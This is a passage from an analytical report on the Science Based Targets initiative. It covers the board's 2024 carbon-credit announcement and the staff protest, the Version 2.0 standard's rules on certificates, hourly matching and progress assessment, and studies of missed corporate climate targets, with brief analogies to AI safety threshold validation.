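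Back-checks would be harder to use for judging whether a target is ambitious enough. The engineers in Gujarat could check whether an auditor had told the truth by returning to the chimney and measuring the same pollutant again. A second reviewer of a climate target can repeat the calculation and notice a missing factory or a misapplied rule, but has no independent measurement of how ambitious the target should be. If the criteria are too weak, two reviewers who apply them correctly will both approve a weak target. Likewise, a second team could rerun an AI developer's tests on a model, but the results would not show whether the safety threshold was strict enough.

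Waiting for results doesn't solve this, because a company that meets its 2031 target may have had an easy one. Gujarat's auditors also had no power over the legal limits, so they could help a client only by misreporting its emissions. The SBTi group both writes and applies its limits, so it can make approval easier without anyone misreporting anything. Random assignment and back-checks would therefore do little about the remaining conflict between the charity and its subsidiary. To reduce that conflict, the SBTi would have to stop using profits from validation to fund the writing of its criteria.

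## Revising the criteria

Under the SBTi's rules, a council of outside experts has to approve a new standard, and the trustees then have to adopt it. In April 2024 the trustees announced a change to the criteria before the council had considered it, and most of the staff protested.

### Who decides

The SBTi (2024) has a written procedure for developing standards, dated December 2023. Anyone can request a new standard or a revision, and the request then goes through these steps.

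| Step | Who decides | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Project request | Chief executive for major projects, chief technical officer for minor ones | The requester gets feedback if the answer is no |
| Research and drafting | The SBTi's Technical Department | It may set up a group of outside experts to advise it |
| Permission to consult | Technical Council | The council votes on a consultation draft |
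| Public consultation | Technical Department | At least 60 days, open to everyone; new standards need a second round of at least 45 days |
| Approval | Technical Council | Consensus if possible, otherwise 60% of the members present |
| Adoption | Board of Trustees | The board adopts the text, rejects it or postpones its decision |

If ten members attend a meeting, six can therefore approve a standard over the objections of the other four. The text then goes to the board, which must adopt it before it becomes an SBTi standard.

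The board can reject a text for reasons that include cost, timing, legal problems and a poor fit with the SBTi's strategy. It then has to send its concerns to the council's chair and vice chair, who work out a response with the chief technical officer. The board therefore can't write a rule itself, but it appoints the council's members and can keep rejecting a text until it gets one it likes.

SBTi staff also have more influence than the two votes suggest. They write the drafts, and the chief technical officer decides when each one is ready for the council. Staff can also issue an "interpretation" of an unclear criterion, which affects how reviewers assess companies. The vaguer the criterion, the more of its meaning staff can settle this way. They have to consult SBTi Services first, but they don't need a council vote.

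Dropping a rule is also quicker than adding one. The SBTi can suspend a clause that does little to reduce emissions if the council and the board agree and interested parties have had 30 days to comment. A stricter clause needs research, a draft and at least 60 days of public consultation. A validator of AI safety thresholds would probably want to be able to add rules faster than it drops them, because a new danger could appear before a consultation had finished.

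### The April 2024 announcement

The dispute concerned environmental attribute certificates, which are tradable and let the buyer claim an environmental benefit. Some, called carbon credits, represent emissions that a project has cut or avoided. Others describe how a product was made, such as electricity from a wind farm or low-carbon steel.

Suppose a retailer promises to cut its scope 3 emissions by 420,000 tonnes but cuts only 300,000. Under Version 1, it misses its target. If carbon credits counted, it could buy 120,000 tonnes' worth and meet the target without any further changes to its supply chain.

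On 9 April 2024 the trustees of the SBTi announced that it "has decided to extend" the use of certificates for scope 3 emissions (SBTi, 2024). They promised a first draft of the rules and limits by July. The SBTi would not judge the quality of individual carbon credits, which the trustees thought other organizations were better placed to do.

The trustees argued that certificates could be an additional tool against climate change if the rules for using them were based on scientific evidence. Companies could pay for cuts elsewhere while they developed the technology to eliminate emissions at their source. The trustees also cited six months of consultation and a summary of the responses to an SBTi survey.

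Their supporters included one of the SBTi's founders. Maria Mendiluce, chief executive of the We Mean Business Coalition, welcomed the change because companies needed more clarity about scope 3 and climate projects in poorer countries needed money, according to Trellis' *‘Existential crisis’ at SBTi inflames rift over future of net-zero organization* (2024). VCMI, which writes rules for companies that use carbon credits, said most companies were struggling to meet their scope 3 goals. ICVCM, a body concerned with the integrity of the carbon market, also approved. Both organizations would matter more if companies bought more credits, but scope 3 goals really are hard to meet, because a company often can't trace these emissions to particular suppliers, let alone make those suppliers cut them.

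The next day, SBTi staff wrote to the board demanding that Luiz Amaral, the chief executive, and the trustees who had supported the policy resign, and that the board withdraw it, according to Reuters' *Climate target group in turmoil over carbon offsetting plan* (2024). Bloomberg's *Climate Group in Tumult Over New Guidelines for Carbon Market* (2024) adds that the staff accused Amaral of failing to inform them adequately about the decision.

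Another staff letter, reprinted in full in Trellis' *Read the leaked protest letter from SBTi staff* (2024), sets out the procedural complaint. Its signatories, who described themselves as "an overwhelming majority" of the staff, wrote that the board had neither informed nor consulted the Technical Council. The survey summary the board relied on contained respondents' own descriptions of their evidence, and staff had not finished assessing that evidence.

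Outside critics objected to the substance as well. NewClimate Institute's *The SBTi Board's statement on carbon credits is not grounded in science* (2024) argued that the announcement contradicted the advice of a United Nations expert group on net zero. *Climate-targets group should rescind its endorsement of carbon offsets* (Anderegg, Blanchard and Peñuelas, 2024), published in *Nature*, raised concerns shared by other researchers on forests and carbon markets. Paul Schreiber of the campaign group Reclaim Finance, who sat on an SBTi advisory group, told Trellis that he would stop working with the SBTi unless the board retracted the statement.

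### The step in dispute

The trustees clarified their announcement on 12 April, saying that the SBTi's standards had not changed and that any change would go through research, drafting, consultation, council approval and adoption by the board. In an update on 19 April, they called the announcement a "strategic steer" to explore certificates further and regretted that it had been "open to misinterpretation" (SBTi, 2024).

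The main step in dispute was the Technical Council's approval. The procedure lets the board make the final decision on a standard only after the council has approved a text, and in April 2024 the council had no text to consider. Outsiders couldn't have checked the procedure on the day of the announcement, because the SBTi didn't publish it until two days later.

The board was right that it could give strategic direction. It approves the SBTi's strategy and annual program of work on standards, so it could have asked staff to study certificates. But staff were already studying them, using evidence they had collected between September and November 2023, so an instruction to explore the subject further would have added little. In the original wording, the board announced the outcome of that work before staff had finished it, and staff interpreted that wording in the natural way.

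The board was also right that no standard had changed, and the retailer in the example still couldn't have used credits. But the council might have felt bound by the announcement, because disagreeing would have meant rejecting a policy that the people who appointed its members had already publicly presented as decided. The staff forced the board to describe the announcement as a steer, which gave the council back some freedom to disagree.

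The procedure did little to correct the board. It allows anyone to complain about how the SBTi develops a standard, but it makes the trustees themselves responsible for the integrity of the process. Leaked letters and bad publicity did more than any formal check. A smaller validator whose staff feared for their jobs might not have had even that protection.

### The evidence reviews

On 30 July 2024 the SBTi released several of the studies that the trustees had not waited for. *Evidence Synthesis Report Part 1* (Borjigin-Wang, Benson and Patrizio, 2024) assessed 111 submissions about carbon credits and found 71 at least partly relevant. It sorted the evidence into three tiers by type, with peer-reviewed research mostly in the upper two and commentary, news and unreviewed reports mostly in the lowest.

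Evidence in the upper tiers suggested that various types of credit fail to deliver the emissions cuts they represent, while evidence in the lowest tier was evenly split. Sixteen of the 19 submissions on company claims opposed letting companies say that credits had offset their emissions.

The trustees had promised "guardrails" to separate acceptable certificates from the rest. But no submission systematically identified the features that distinguish credits that work from those that don't, so the SBTi had little evidence on which to base such rules, at least for carbon credits.

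Borjigin-Wang and her colleagues rightly warn against generalizing from their findings. They assessed what people chose to submit, which was not a representative sample of research. They also covered only carbon credits, so their findings don't show how effective certificates for electricity or steel are. The SBTi had separately commissioned an independent review of the academic literature in December 2023 to examine how well credits work as a substitute for cutting emissions directly, according to its *Statement on Evidensia-led systematic literature review* (2024).

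The SBTi also published a discussion paper on scope 3 that day. NewClimate Institute's *SBTi’s plans for its net zero standard revision* (2024) concluded that the discussion paper ruled out using credits from outside the value chain to meet targets. But SBTi's *Developing the Corporate Net-Zero Standard* describes the paper as initial thinking that proposed no criteria.

Some people in the carbon market were disappointed. S&P Global (2024) quoted Tommy Ricketts, head of the credit ratings agency BeZero Carbon, who expected more companies to leave the SBTi over the next year because it had again failed to give them clear guidance. Even if some did leave, the number of companies with validated targets grew by about three-quarters between July 2024 and the end of 2025.

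By then Amaral had left. In SBTi's *Luiz Amaral to step down as CEO of Science Based Targets initiative* (2024), published on 2 July, he cited personal reasons that needed his full attention. As Energy Daily reported, he didn't mention the dispute. His departure met one of the staff's demands, but there is no public evidence that the dispute caused it. Susan Jenny Ehr, the chief legal officer, took over until the SBTi chose David Kennedy as the next chief executive, an appointment WWF welcomed. Starace, who chaired the board when Amaral resigned, was still chair two years later.

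### From the first draft to the final text

In 2024 the SBTi planned to publish a draft of Version 2.0 by the end of the year and hold one round of consultation. Instead, it published drafts in March and November 2025 and consulted on both, although its procedure does not require a second round for revisions. The final text followed in June 2026. Five working groups with members from companies, universities and campaign organizations advised on the revision but had no vote.

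The revision took more than two years. An evidence review and a second consultation gave critics more chances to find mistakes. Meanwhile, companies kept setting targets under criteria that the SBTi had already decided to replace.

The certificates at the center of the April 2024 dispute appear in the final text in a narrower form. Watson (2026) explains in *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* that companies should first cut emissions from their own activities and their suppliers' activities. If they can't, they may act within a system they share with others, such as an electricity grid or a farming region. If that is also impossible, they may act elsewhere in the same industry.

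Suppose a food company buys wheat from a region where grain from many farms goes into the same silos. It can't show which farm grew its wheat, but it could pay farmers in the region to use less fertilizer. According to Hans and Mooldijk, the company would have to describe this as a contribution to the system, not as a cut in its own emissions. Offsetting still doesn't count toward a target.

This is a better rule than the one the trustees seemed to announce, because it lets the public distinguish a company's contributions from cuts in its emissions. A second SBTi evidence report, published in March 2025, supports this distinction, as it found limited agreement on whether certificates can back claims about a company's emissions. But the final rule is broader than the 2024 announcement in one respect, since companies can use these shared measures for all three scopes, not only scope 3.

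Version 2.0 loosens the criteria in some ways, by giving companies more choice in setting targets, but it also adds some duties. From 2035, Category A companies will have to support the removal of carbon dioxide equal to at least 1% of their emissions across all three scopes.

### Hourly matching of clean electricity

The consultation drafts required hourly matching, but the final text made it voluntary. A company that matches hourly needs clean electricity generated in the same hour it uses the power. With annual matching, it can buy certificates for as much clean electricity as it used over the year, regardless of when that electricity was generated.

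Suppose a factory uses 10 megawatt-hours of electricity every hour, or 240 a day. It buys certificates from a solar farm that generates 30 megawatt-hours an hour for eight hours every day, also 240 a day. The factory has matched 100% of its electricity if matching is measured over the year, but only 33% if it is measured hour by hour, because it used only 80 megawatt-hours a day while the solar farm was generating. It may be running on coal or gas for the other sixteen hours.

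To match 50% by the hour, the factory would need another 40 megawatt-hours of clean electricity outside the sunny hours, from sources such as wind, nuclear power or batteries. To match 90%, it would need 136. Supporters of hourly matching want companies to pay for this kind of supply, since another solar farm in the same place would not help the factory at night.

According to Hans and Mooldijk, the drafts required large electricity users to start phasing in hourly matching by 2030. Companies that use about 10 gigawatt-hours or more a year count as large, so the factory would have qualified easily. In the final text, large users only have to report how much of their electricity they match by the hour. They can earn public recognition for matching at least 50%, a threshold that later rises to 75% and then 90%.

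Watson, who heads the SBTi's work on corporate standards, says the voluntary approach lets companies adopt hourly matching "where feasible" without creating unintended barriers to climate action in the near term. She expects the reporting duty to improve data and prepare for any future requirement. Hans and Mooldijk call the change a missed opportunity because they think hourly matching is essential for a clean grid. The final text still limits certificates to electricity from the same grid region as the company's demand and from power plants no more than 15 years old.

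### Correcting a rule or giving way to pressure

A standard setter may drop a requirement because companies can't meet it or because they don't want to. These reasons can be hard to tell apart, since a company that finds a rule expensive has an incentive to call it impossible.

If hourly matching had been unworkable only in some places, the SBTi could have exempted countries where companies can't buy hourly certificates, or started with a lower percentage. Instead, it removed the requirement everywhere. It can't easily argue that large users lack the necessary data, because it still requires them to report hourly figures. The remaining explanation is the cost and supply of clean electricity at night, which may be serious obstacles in some markets but are unlikely to be equally serious in all of them.

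However, the SBTi kept the reporting duty, which it would probably have dropped too if it had simply been giving way to large electricity users. The reports could embarrass a company that claims 100% clean electricity but matches only a third of it by the hour. The SBTi also opened a call for evidence on hourly matching in June 2026, which would be an odd step if it had abandoned the idea. On balance, the SBTi retreated further than practical problems alone would justify, but it left itself a way to reverse the change.

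Consultation responses should help outsiders judge such changes. The SBTi's procedure requires it to publish every comment, sorted by type of respondent, and its staff must explain to the council how they dealt with the main objections. In her announcement, Watson doesn't identify who asked for the voluntary approach, so readers can't tell whether power companies, manufacturers or campaign groups wanted it.

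The reasons respondents give matter more than the number on each side. If 80 of 100 respondents were companies and 60 of those companies opposed hourly matching, the SBTi could report that most respondents were against it even if every campaign group and academic supported it. Anyone can use simple arithmetic to check NewClimate Institute's objection that revenue-based measures depend on prices. Others can also test a company's claim that nobody sells hourly certificates in its country, but they can't test a response that only calls the rule too burdensome.

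### How the SBTi compares with other standard setters

Oxford's Smith School examined these questions in its September 2026 review of five standard setters: the SBTi, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IFRS Foundation's International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB).

Between October 2025 and June 2026, the researchers compared the organizations' documents with established good practice and spoke to people at all five. They looked at governance, independence, strategy, and how the organizations develop their standards. They did not score or rank the five or judge the technical quality of their standards. The IKEA Foundation, the SBTi's main remaining donor, paid for the review and gave guidance during it. The researchers disclose this and criticize the SBTi, but a review with a different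 funder would carry more weight.

They found that all five organizations have clear rules on who does what, and that the weaknesses lie more in how they apply those rules and how much of this the public can see. At several of them, outsiders have trouble tracing how comments and evidence led to the final decision. A record of this would be useful for decisions like the hourly matching change.

The most important difference for the SBTi is who checks that the organization has followed its own procedure.

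| Standard setter | Who approves the text of a standard | Who checks the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| SBTi | Technical Council | Board of Trustees |
| Greenhouse Gas Protocol | Independent Standards Board | Steering Committee, its highest body |
| GRI | Global Sustainability Standards Board | A separate oversight committee |
| ISO | Technical committees | A separate management board |
| ISSB | The ISSB itself | A committee of the IFRS Foundation's trustees |

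In April 2024, staff accused the body responsible for enforcing the procedure of bypassing it. At GRI or ISO, a separate committee could have examined the complaint. The Smith School suggests that such committees could draw half their members from outside the organization. For the SBTi, adding such a committee would be easier than separating its finances, and it would address the failure of 2024.

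The review also raises a less visible concern about the chief executive, who under the SBTi's rules can attend Technical Council meetings only as an observer and can't speak unless invited. The SBTi publishes the minutes. The researchers accept that these rules protect individual votes but doubt that this is enough, because the SBTi's executives decide the broader strategy within which the council works. Once the leadership has promised companies a more "pragmatic" standard, council members may feel pressure to deliver one even if nobody interferes with a vote. Such pressure is a subtler version of what happened in 2024, and would be harder for staff to protest against because it breaks no rule.

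The SBTi is more open about its experts than ISO. It names the members of its working groups, while ISO keeps its experts' names private. ISO argues that its standards represent national positions and that publishing names would make individual experts seem too important. The researchers reply that without the names, outsiders can't tell whether one industry dominated the drafting.

That problem could affect the SBTi indirectly, because companies calculate their emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which now develops some standards jointly with ISO. Danny Cullenward resigned from the Protocol's Independent Standards Board in June 2026, partly because he believed the confidential membership of the joint groups favored industry. If those groups weakened the accounting rules, a target could become easier to meet without a vote by the SBTi's council or trustees.

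## Checking whether companies meet their targets

However a company calculates its emissions, someone has to compare the final figure with its target. Under Version 1, nobody at the SBTi did this. Version 2.0, published in June 2026, adds a check at the end of each five-year target, but at publication the SBTi had not yet decided how much progress a company would need to show.

### The gap in Version 1

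The SBTi doesn't certify whether companies have met their targets. A company that won approval in 2021 for a 42% cut in emissions by 2030, for example, reports its emissions every year and, after five years, reviews whether the target still meets the current criteria. In 2031 it can announce that it met the target, admit that it failed or say nothing.

Net Zero Tracker's *Intent to integrity* argues that the old standard did not specify how companies would carry out their long-term pledges. Alberto Carrillo Pineda, the SBTi's chief technical officer, told S&P Global (2026) that the revision turns to how companies will implement their targets and what difficulties they face. The lack of detail on implementation mattered less when most targets still had years to run. *Assessing and communicating progress*, a chapter of the SBTi's first consultation draft, says a growing number of companies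 are reaching the end of their targets.

Many existing targets may still expire without a compulsory check. More than 11,000 companies have near-term targets under the old rules, and S&P Global reports that these stay valid until the end of their cycle. SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* (2026) lists the progress assessment among several elements that "will be available" under Version 1, which suggests that it is optional. If so, a company with a 2030 target could reach 2030 without submitting results for assessment.

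### Annual reports and audited data

A company with Version 2.0 targets must publish a progress report every year. The report gives the company's scope 1 and scope 2 emissions, its progress against each target, the actions it has taken and any material barriers. The company must report the two scopes separately, because a large cut in emissions from purchased electricity (scope 2) could hide a rise in emissions from its own factories (scope 1).

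The SBTi recommends but does not require a full scope 3 inventory in these annual reports. A company whose scope 3 target is for its suppliers to set climate targets could therefore report for four years that more of them had done so, without publishing the emissions from the goods and services it buys from them.

The validation body doesn't have to review these reports as they appear, but it checks at the end of the cycle whether the company published them. If a company whose target ends in December 2031 stopped reporting in 2028, investors might notice, but under the standard's timetable the validation body might not formally deal with it until 2032.

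| When | What the company does | What the validation body does |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | Reports emissions, progress, actions and barriers | No annual review required |
| From the end of 2029 | May submit targets for 2032 to 2036 | Reviews the new targets |
| By the end of 2032 | Submits its progress assessment and any new targets | Completes the end-of-cycle assessment |
| Within six months of the assessment | Lets the SBTi publish relevant results on the dashboard | No further step required |

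Larger companies must have an independent auditor give at least limited assurance on their base-year data at the start of the cycle, and on the data and calculations in their progress assessment at the end. In the years between, they only have to report whether anyone has assured their figures. In its first draft, the SBTi asked whether assurance of all supporting data should be required or recommended. The final text requires it for Category A companies and recommends it for Category B.

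The base-year audit matters because an inflated starting figure makes a target easier to meet. For example, a company that plans to cut its scope 1 emissions in a straight line from 100,000 tonnes in 2026 to 10,000 in 2050 has a target of 81,250 tonnes for 2031. If it really emitted only 95,000 tonnes in 2026, it has to cut 13,750 tonnes to meet that target. With an accurate base year and the same 2050 endpoint, it would have had to cut 17,708 tonnes by 2031.

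A company can also appear to make progress by selling a factory. If the example company sold a plant that emitted 15,000 tonnes a year, its emissions would fall to 85,000 tonnes, even though the plant might keep polluting under a new owner. Version 2.0 therefore requires a company to recalculate its base-year emissions when changes such as sales and acquisitions alter any scope by 5% or more. After the sale, the company's base-year emissions would also be 85,000 tonnes, so it would have made no progress.

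The 5% limit leaves some room for this tactic. If the company sold a plant that emitted 4,000 tonnes and nothing else changed, it wouldn't have to recalculate. The sale would provide 21% of the 18,750-tonne cut it had promised.

### What the end-of-cycle assessment decides

The company writes its own progress assessment. It compares emissions in the base year and the target year for each scope, reports on each target separately and explains what hindered its progress. The validation body then checks the submission against the end-of-cycle criteria.

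These criteria require a company to measure and explain its progress, but not to have met its target. A company that promised a 19% cut and achieved none could in principle satisfy them with complete figures, an auditor's opinion and a full account of the barriers. The SBTi leaves verification of the data to the company's auditor, so Hans and Mooldijk overstate the change when they write that the SBTi is now verifying companies' progress for the first time.

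A company will face a test of its results only if it wants new targets after its first cycle. The SBTi intends to set minimum progress criteria for such companies in a separate Assurance Manual. If the minimum were half the promised cut, the example company would have to cut its emissions to 90,625 tonnes by 2031. If it were 90%, the limit would be 83,125 tonnes. Until the SBTi publishes a figure, a company setting a target can't know how far it may fall short and still stay in the system.

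Version 2.0 already ties one benefit to results. Companies can earn public recognition for funding climate action beyond their own targets, but in later cycles they must first show "substantial progress" toward the targets they set under Version 2.0. That progress must be consistent with the expected trajectory for each target. The SBTi could use the same test for new targets, although it would have to define "substantial" more precisely.

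Any minimum would be hard to apply because the SBTi strongly encourages companies to submit new targets before the old ones end. A reviewer who approved a company's new targets in 2030 would have final figures only up to 2029 and couldn't know whether the company would miss its 2031 target. The Assurance Manual could solve this by making early approvals provisional until the end-of-cycle assessment.

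A company can also avoid the minimum by leaving the scheme. According to Hans and Mooldijk, neither version requires a company to set another near-term target after its first. A company that expected to fail could let its target expire and describe its departure as a change of strategy.

### Best efforts

Companies pursue Version 2.0 targets on a "best-efforts basis". The SBTi expects a company to take every step within its control or influence that its targets reasonably require. The company must also identify, report and manage the outside conditions its targets depend on. A company that misses its target may set a new one if it shows that it used the means available and took credible action to address the barriers.

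Some excuses will be easy to judge. Suppose the example company planned to replace its gas boilers with electric ones. It has a good explanation if it applied for a larger grid connection in 2027 and the network operator couldn't provide one until 2033, but not if it had the connection and spent the money on a new warehouse.

It is harder to judge a company that could get the boilers and the connection but found that they cost twice as much as it expected. Under a related rule in Version 2.0, companies that want to count measures taken elsewhere in their industry must first prove a "structural constraint", and cost alone doesn't qualify. But they have to try direct measures only "where feasible", which the SBTi defines as achievable on reasonable commercial terms compared with industry norms. A company could cite that definition to argue that the boilers were too expensive, and a validation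 body could cite the rule on structural constraints to reject the argument.

Such disputes will probably be common. In a poll by The Conference Board, the business research group that published *Emission Impossible*, 55% of executives named capital allocation, cost or return on investment as a likely reason for adjusting or delaying their climate targets.

The audit won't settle these disputes, because it covers only data and calculations. An auditor can confirm that the boilers still burn gas and can calculate their emissions, but doesn't have to decide whether the company tried hard enough to replace them. The validation body has to judge that largely from the company's explanation.

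The validation body can check a company's excuse for missing a target against its original submission, which must describe what could materially affect its ability to meet the target. If a company blames a grid delay in 2032, the excuse is more credible if its 2027 submission listed that risk and included a plan for dealing with it. Careful companies will respond by listing every conceivable obstacle. The SBTi states that disclosing a dependency doesn't reduce a company's responsibility, but a long list would still make almost any failure look foreseeable.

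### Resetting a missed target

Suppose the example company's emissions don't fall at all before 2031. Version 2.0 then requires a new line from its current emissions, which are still 100,000 tonnes, to 10,000 tonnes in 2050:

new yearly cut = (100,000 − 10,000) ÷ 19 = 4,737 tonnes

The original line required cuts of 3,750 tonnes a year. The SBTi presents the steeper rate as the consequence of a miss. That rate keeps the company heading for 10,000 tonnes in 2050, but it doesn't make up for the extra emissions before then. The company would have emitted 1,320,000 tonnes between 2026 and 2050 on the original line. It will now emit 1,545,000 tonnes, which is 225,000 tonnes (17%) more.

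| Emissions in 2031 | New yearly cut | Target for 2036 | Extra emissions by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81,250 tonnes (target met) | 3,750 tonnes | 62,500 tonnes | None |
| 90,000 tonnes | 4,211 tonnes | 68,947 tonnes | 105,000 tonnes (8%) |
| 100,000 tonnes | 4,737 tonnes | 76,316 tonnes | 225,000 tonnes (17%) |
| 110,000 tonnes | 5,263 tonnes | 83,684 tonnes | 345,000 tonnes (26%) |

A company that let its emissions rise to 110,000 tonnes would get an easier target for 2036 than the one it had missed in 2031. It would have to cut faster than a company that had met its 2031 target, but from a much higher level.

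Most of the extra emissions come after the company misses its target. By 2031, the company with flat emissions has emitted 46,875 tonnes more than its original line allowed. It emits the other 178,125 tonnes later, while meeting its new targets. Under the reset, the company therefore doesn't have to make up for the first excess and can add another almost four times as large.

To stay within its original total, this company would have to reach 10,000 tonnes by 2045 and cut 6,429 tonnes a year until then. That is 71% faster than the rate it just failed to achieve, so it might well give up. The SBTi only recommends that companies that miss their targets pay to remove carbon from the atmosphere, and such removals don't count toward the target.

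The SBTi says it keeps these companies because many set targets in good faith and then met obstacles they couldn't control. Its chair lists limited information about supply chains, technologies that weren't available at scale and investment cycles that didn't match the target period. Companies that go through the assessment have to keep publishing their emissions and set a steeper target, and the SBTi can't require either from companies outside its system. Companies that are removed also don't reliably return. Few of those that lost their commitments in March 2024 for missing a submission deadline had come back with a net-zero target a year later.

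This argument is convincing for a company that reached 90,000 tonnes and could explain the remaining shortfall. It is much weaker for one that made no progress, and weaker still after a second miss. If emissions stayed flat until 2036, the total excess would double to 450,000 tonnes and the company would again get a new line. The minimum progress criteria will have to limit how often this can happen.

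The SBTi could let a company that missed its target stay in the program and still make the miss easy to see. Its dashboard could show the old target, the result and the extra emissions next to the new target. Version 2.0 requires companies to let the SBTi publish "relevant information" from the assessment but doesn't specify what that includes.

A reset also suits climate targets better than it would suit AI safety thresholds. A late cut in emissions still limits warming, but if a developer released a dangerous model in 2031 with safeguards that were too weak, strengthening them in 2036 wouldn't undo the harm.

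### What happened to targets that ended in 2020

The best evidence on whether companies keep their climate promises comes from targets that have expired. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. It used the companies' annual answers to CDP and included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a company's scope 1 or scope 2 emissions. On average, the companies had promised a cut of about 24%.

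| Outcome | Companies | Share | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% | The company reported that it had met the target |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | The company still reported on the target in 2021 and had not met it |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | The company stopped reporting on the target before 2021 without having met it |

The study excluded companies that had stopped answering CDP altogether, so every company in the last group kept reporting to CDP but dropped this target from its answers. Only 15% of these targets disappeared in 2020, which means the pandemic can't explain why most of them were dropped.

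Finnair, for example, didn't mention its 2020 target in its financial statements when that year arrived, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

Companies whose targets disappeared didn't always miss them. Some replaced theirs with a more demanding target, and as a group these companies cut their emissions about as much as those that succeeded. For disappeared targets that covered total emissions, Jiang and colleagues could work out the result from the companies' own figures, and 63.2% of these companies would have failed. If that rate held for all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, about 290 of the 1,041 companies (28%) missed their targets, more than three times the share that reported failing.

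Companies rarely drew attention to missed targets. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed, and only 26 of these reports acknowledged the failure. Twelve companies issued press releases about their results, and all twelve had met their targets. News media covered only three failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, all of which the companies had already admitted.

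The researchers then compared companies that missed their targets with companies that met them, before and after the results came out. They found no significant difference in share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or environmental proposals from shareholders. Because so few companies failed, they could have overlooked a small penalty. But when companies first announced these targets, their media sentiment and environmental ratings had improved significantly.

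NewClimate Institute's *To make progress on climate we need to hold companies to account* cites the study as evidence that the present system rewards ambition over action. The findings support this, but NewClimate Institute counts missed and abandoned targets together as about 400 failures to deliver, even though companies replaced some of the abandoned targets with stricter ones.

The most worrying result for a validator is that companies may be at a disadvantage if they are honest about missing their targets. Shares in Kraft Heinz and FedEx fell by about 5.8% and 4.2% more than expected around the news of their failures, and both faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases aren't enough to establish that the news caused the falls. But if only candid companies attract bad publicity, others have a reason to keep quiet. A validator could remove this disadvantage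 by publishing every company's result in the same place and on the same schedule.

Stricter rules can also encourage companies to drop their targets quietly. Targets disappeared more often in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure or carbon pricing. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies there were under more pressure to meet their targets and found it less damaging to drop one than to miss it. They add that success rates elsewhere may simply reflect less reliable reporting. If their first explanation is right, the SBTi should expect some companies to withdraw shortly before their first end-of-cycle assessment, and it should record on the dashboard that they left without being assessed.

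The study also found that companies with more demanding targets were no more likely to miss them, so overambition probably doesn't explain the failures. But the companies had chosen their own targets, and most presumably chose ones they expected to reach, so the result doesn't show that they could have met whatever minimum an outside body imposed.

### Certificates and reported progress

A company can meet a target for purchased electricity without any change in what power stations emit. Companies calculate scope 2 emissions in two ways. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based method uses the emissions of the electricity the company has contracted for or bought certificates for.

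Suppose a factory uses 50,000 megawatt-hours a year from a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Its location-based emissions are 20,000 tonnes. If it buys certificates from a wind farm for 30,000 megawatt-hours, its market-based emissions fall by 60% to 8,000 tonnes. If the wind farm would have produced the same electricity anyway, total emissions don't change.

*Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (Bjørn, Lloyd, Brander and Matthews, 2022) raises the concern that companies with approved targets may report progress that comes from buying certificates rather than from additional clean electricity. Jiang and colleagues list it among the papers skeptical of corporate climate targets.

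More recently, the Conference Board found that median scope 2 emissions among S&P 500 companies fell by about 39% between 2021 and 2025 under the location-based method, but by about 59% under the market-based one. The 20-point gap is only a rough measure of what certificates contributed, because it compares two medians and includes other kinds of contract. It also doesn't show how many of those contracts led anyone to build new clean power.

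Version 2.0 deals with the problem partly by having companies set their scope 2 targets from location-based emissions and requiring them to report certificates separately, though they can still use certificates to meet a target. The SBTi also requires companies to buy certificates only from programs that demonstrate they are helping to decarbonize the grid or industry concerned, but it has not yet developed its process for recognizing such programs.

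A company could therefore still meet its target under Version 2.0 without its emissions falling, especially if its electricity use is growing. If the dashboard shows only the target's status, customers won't be able to tell whether emissions fell.

### Whether validation itself reduces emissions

Even if most companies with approved targets cut their emissions, this wouldn't show that the SBTi caused the cuts. They could also result from what researchers call selection. Companies choose whether to apply, and a company that has already ordered electric boilers has more reason to seek approval than one that expects its emissions to rise.

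The 2020 data show signs of selection. Companies with targets for that year had higher market values and better environmental performance than other companies that reported to CDP. Jiang and colleagues also found that companies that set targets in later years tended to perform worse. A comparison of early and late applicants to the SBTi could therefore reflect differences between the companies as well as any effect of approval.

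Comparing companies with and without validated targets can overstate the effect of validation, because the companies that apply may already be cutting emissions faster. Suppose validated companies cut their emissions by 5% a year and similar companies without approval cut theirs by 2%. If the validated companies were already cutting by 4% a year before they applied, and the others by 2%, only one point of the three-point difference appeared after approval. Even that point may not be due to the SBTi, because companies might apply just after committing to investments that would have sped up their cuts anyway.

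The available studies don't separate any effect of validation from existing differences between companies that seek it and those that don't. Jiang and her colleagues compare companies by how their targets ended, not by whether the SBTi had approved those targets. Their data go back to 2010, so some of the targets are older than the SBTi. The data also come mainly from companies' own reports and leave out scope 3 targets.

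The Conference Board found that about 58% of S&P 500 companies with scope 1 targets, and 62% of those with scope 3 targets, had reported flat or rising emissions since 2021. These figures cover all companies with such targets, whether or not an outside body had approved them. Emissions in 2021 may also have been unusually low because of the pandemic.

Studies including *Science-based targets: on target?* by Giesekam and colleagues (2021) gave early evidence that some companies were behind schedule on their long-term targets. Researchers usually judge progress by assuming equal cuts every year, which is unfair to a company that will close a large plant in the final year. Being behind schedule also doesn't show what the company would have done without a target.

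A high success rate could be misleading, because companies would meet most of their targets if a validator approved only easy ones. Researchers therefore need to compare emissions as well as success rates.

The SBTi could produce better evidence with an experiment. SBTi Services could take 1,000 companies that had never applied and offer free validation to a random half. Suppose 50% of the companies with the offer got an approved target, compared with 10% of the others. If emissions then fell by two percentage points more across all the companies with the offer, the effect of an approved target on the companies that the offer persuaded would be about five points (2 ÷ 0.4), provided that the offer affected emissions only by leading companies to get approved targets.

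Such an experiment would measure the combined effect of setting a target and having it approved. To isolate the effect of the outside review, SBTi Services would need a third group of companies that got the same help setting a target but no judgment on whether it was strict enough.

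## Using a private validator in law and public procurement

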